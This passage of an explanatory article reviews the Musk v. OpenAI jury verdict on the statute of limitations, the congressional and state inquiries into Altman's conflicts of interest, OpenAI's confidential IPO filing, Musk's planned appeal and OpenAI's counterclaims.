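James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, four days before Altman testified. Comer said the committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they have invested in. He asked for a briefing about the audit committee that OpenAI's new board created to review conflicts of interest, including Altman's, and for all documents about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. The deadline was 22 May.

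The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and it relied mostly on newspaper reports. It also slightly overstated the case when it repeated that the old board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments. None of the six incidents McCauley confirmed in her deposition concerned those investments. As of early December 2026, the committee does not seem to have published any findings or a reply from OpenAI.

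Ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the day Altman testified. They accused him of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains that the states have an interest because their pension funds hold pooled investments that would probably include OpenAI once it was listed, making the states "forced buyers".

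The accusation of self-dealing goes further than the public evidence supports, but the request to the SEC was modest, because US securities rules already require a company that goes public to disclose large transactions in which its executives have a material interest. The SEC declined to comment and has not announced a review.

OpenAI filed its preliminary IPO paperwork confidentially on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so the public cannot yet read what it disclosed about Altman. Some details have leaked. Wallstreetcn, citing The Information, reports that 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. That term covers big investors such as Microsoft, which sells OpenAI much of its computing power, so the figure reveals little about Altman's own holdings.

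A much larger group of 42 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* describes an investigation into advertising, user data, the treatment of minors and safety policies. The investigation is separate from the letter to the SEC and does not appear to concern Altman's investments.

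Dina reports that Altman has ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI must publish its filing before it can sell shares to the public, but it may not do so until 2027 or later. Until then, the list that Molo showed the court is the most detailed public account of Altman's interests.

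## What the verdict decided about Altman

The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. Altman won outright, but the jurors gave no opinion on his honesty, his investments or OpenAI's structure.

### The closing arguments

Altman and Brockman attended the closing arguments on 14 May. Musk was in China with President Trump, and Molo told jurors that Musk was "sorry he could not be here", according to CP24 (2026).

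Molo focused his closing on Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman" and could not win otherwise. That was legally wrong, because Musk had to prove his claims whatever jurors thought of Altman, and OpenAI's defence that Musk sued too late depended mostly on what Musk had known.

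Molo had more to say about Brockman's personal enrichment than about Altman's. The Mendocino Voice reports that Brockman had promised the nonprofit $100,000, hoping to encourage other donors, and never paid it. He put no money into the for-profit either, but his stake is worth $30 billion, a figure that Molo repeated several times. Altman was harder to attack on this subject because he had given the nonprofit money and held no shares of his own in the company.

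Molo also argued that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he said its leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit. He said that after the $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023, they gave up on safety and open source and "enriched investors and insiders". The claim about 2019 weakened the claim about 2023, because if the nonprofit had been a shell since 2019, Musk had waited five years to complain.

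Sarah Eddy answered that Musk was the one "contradicted by every other witness and all the documents", according to California Insider. She said that the other founders had refused in 2017 to "turn the keys over to any one person, especially Elon Musk", and that even "the mother of his children" could not support his story. She also said that nobody had produced a document restricting his donations, and she was right that none did. But "all the documents" was an exaggeration, since Brockman had written in 2017 that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him.

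William Savitt mocked the idea that "the Midas touch of Elon Musk" had made OpenAI what it is, though his client had told the jury two days earlier that Musk was a critical contributor.

### The verdict

The jury of six women and three men began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. They had heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. While they deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers began hearing evidence on what OpenAI should pay or change if it lost. At 10:23 her courtroom deputy handed her a note that the jury had finished. She had said before closing arguments that she would very likely follow the jury's verdict, and she adopted it at once, ending the hearing on remedies.

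The jury decided quickly in large part because of the verdict form, which Chakraborty goes through in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Question 1 asked whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust. The jurors ticked "YES" and went straight to question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. They ticked "YES" again, and the instructions required them to skip everything else. Two hours is not especially quick for deciding when Musk knew enough to sue, though it would have been very quick for judging OpenAI's whole history.

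### Why Musk was too late

Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024. According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates, which differ for Microsoft because Musk added it to the case later.

| Claim | Defendants | Too late if the clock started before |
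|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group PBC | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 |

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cutoff date for every claim except the one against Microsoft. This is probably a simplification, because that date doesn't fit a two-year limitations period for unjust enrichment.

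The time limit for suing normally starts when the harm happens, but California's discovery rule makes an exception for people who could not have known about it. Under the test described in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before the cut-off. Musk could still win on timing if, by then, he had not discovered the harm, knew of nothing that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have found out with reasonable diligence.

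Suspicion was therefore enough to start the limitations period, but it had to be suspicion that the harm had already happened. A donor who merely fears that a charity will go wrong has no claim yet. This gives some legal support to Musk's remark that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing them do it.

So the question was how much had already happened, to Musk's knowledge, by August 2021:

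- In 2018 Altman sent him the term sheet for the for-profit, which Musk said he had not read.
- In 2019 OpenAI created the for-profit and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Musk agreed in court that he had known about the investment.
- In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model, Musk tweeted that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He stopped paying its rent the same month.
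- In October 2022 he learned about the coming $10 billion investment, which valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

Musk testified that the events of 2019 broke no promise, because a cap on investors' returns was consistent with a nonprofit's goals. He said he realised what had happened only when he saw the size of the 2022 deal, because nobody invests $10 billion without expecting a large return. If the limitations period began then, he sued in time on both claims, with about two months left on unjust enrichment.

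The tweet is hard to reconcile with that account. "Captured" describes something that has already happened, and Musk wrote it more than ten months before the earlier cut-off. He could reply that people exaggerate on Twitter, and that an exclusive licence is a different grievance from a charity losing its assets. But the test was whether a reasonable person would have become suspicious, and Musk would struggle to say he wasn't suspicious when he had publicly announced that Microsoft had captured his charity.

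Eddy offered jurors another way to reach the same result. She argued that any charitable trust ended in September 2020, when Musk's contributions stopped, and that he had not proved a breach before then. On that view, the 2023 deal could not have breached the trust. OpenAI's accounting expert, Louis Dudney, supported her argument by tracing Musk's donations and testifying that the nonprofit had spent all of them on its mission. This argument seems weaker to me than the one about the tweet, because the charity still owned the research those donations had paid for.

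The jurors only ticked a box to say that each claim was filed too late, and did not record which argument persuaded them. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports a finding that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. That is a reasonable inference from the verdict, but the jurors did not record it.

### How Altman's testimony bore on timing

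Altman's most relevant testimony was that he had kept Musk informed about the for-profit in 2018. But jurors didn't have to take his word for much of this, because Musk admitted receiving the term sheet and had written the tweet himself.

Altman's messages to Musk also gave Musk his best excuse for waiting to sue. Subburam reports that Altman had described the for-profit as a structure in which investors "should never expect a profit". Musk testified that after his 2020 tweet, Altman texted him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit. If Musk reasonably relied on such reassurances, he had less reason to suspect anything, so evidence that Altman misled him would have helped Musk on timing as well as on the merits.

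Little of Molo's attack on Altman's honesty made that connection. Former colleagues mostly accused Altman of lying to directors and executives in 2022 and 2023, after the cut-off for the main claim, and those accusations could not show what Musk knew in 2020. Molo's questions about Microsoft terms negotiated after 2020 were more relevant, because the 2018 term sheet did not contain those terms.

Most of Altman's other testimony was irrelevant to the deadline, including what he said about whether Musk had asked for 90 percent of the equity, demoralised the researchers or mentioned his children.

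### What the jury left open

The jurors did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or whether they unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not rule on two of OpenAI's other defences, laches (a plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant) and unclean hands (a plaintiff behaved too badly in the same matter to deserve the court's help).

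None of the eight questions on the form, as Chakraborty describes it, was directly about whether Altman was honest or whether Musk had wanted lasting control of OpenAI. Even if the jury had answered them all, it would have settled those disputes only by implication.

The verdict is also compatible with Altman having misled Musk. A donor who receives false reassurances can still know enough to be suspicious, and the time limit for suing then runs out anyway. MLex therefore overstated the verdict by summarising it as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" the trust.

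### How each side read the result

Savitt told reporters that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury did not rule on Musk's motives, which were relevant to the defence of unclean hands, because it never reached that defence.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" This overstates his case as much as Savitt overstated OpenAI's. The jury did not accept that anyone had stolen anything, and a year earlier the judge had called the existence of a trust a toss-up.

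Calling the deadline a "technicality" is also a little unfair. Deadlines exist partly because memories fade and documents disappear, and this trial had plenty of examples. A jury's verdict sets no legal precedent, although Musk warned that the decision set one for looting charities. The verdict also does not stop the California Attorney General, who was not a party, from enforcing a charitable trust.

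Independent commentators mostly stressed how little the jury had decided. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that "the whole thing ended on a calendar". He thought the case had still harmed OpenAI, because the evidence about its governance is now permanently public. Before the verdict, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote that most legal analysts considered Musk's case weak (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Those analysts may have been right, but the verdict doesn't confirm it, because a strong claim can also be filed too late.

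Local News Matters gave ChatGPT and Musk's chatbot Grok the jury instructions, the verdict form and more than 30 of its own stories, and asked each to fill in the form. ChatGPT's answers favoured Musk, including on timing, and Grok's favoured OpenAI. Neither chatbot had the exhibits or the full testimony, so their answers are weak evidence about the case.

### The appeal

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party normally has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal. This case is still open because the trial covered only the claims that Gonzalez Rogers had chosen to hear early. Molo said he expected to ask her permission to appeal before the remaining claims are resolved.

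As of early December 2026, news reports do not seem to show that Musk has filed the appeal, or that the court has ruled on any motion since the trial. A separate xAI lawsuit, which is easy to confuse with this case, accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. A different judge dismissed it in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

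Goldman reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal on the deadline would be difficult, because the date Musk's time to sue began is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, since they have not heard the witnesses.

The jury's verdict was advisory, so on appeal the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's decision, not the jury's. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though it helps make the outcome look legitimate. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, so Musk's lawyers could attack those findings if they are thin.

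Subburam thinks Musk's best argument on appeal would be Altman's reassurances. He used an AI tool to draft a brief for each side and found both persuasive. He also points out that Gonzalez Rogers found before trial that there was a genuine factual dispute over whether Musk could justifiably rely on what OpenAI told him. That finding helped Musk get to trial, but it is less useful now that the jury and the judge have both decided against him on timing. If Musk did win the appeal, it would probably lead to more proceedings on the claims, not a finding that Altman had lied.

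### OpenAI's counterclaims

The May trial did not cover OpenAI's own claims against Musk. OpenAI filed them in April 2025, accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign" through press statements, social media posts, lawsuits and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets". Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss them that August, as BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reports. OpenAI says he was trying to damage its ability to raise money, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

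Her ruling meant only that OpenAI could pursue the claims. No trial date or settlement appears to have been reported. If the counterclaims go to trial, Altman would be an obvious witness, and his accusation that Musk tried to "kill" OpenAI, which the judge struck from the record in May, would be much more relevant.

### Altman's position at OpenAI

The verdict ended Musk's attempt to have the court remove Altman. Gonzalez Rogers had not yet ruled on how far Musk could pursue such remedies, according to Local News Matters, so she never had to decide whether the evidence about Altman's honesty made him unfit to run a charity.

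Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive in early December 2026, and there is no sign that the board changed his role because of the trial. The directors can still consider everything the witnesses said about him when deciding whether to change it, and no statute of limitations applies to that decision.
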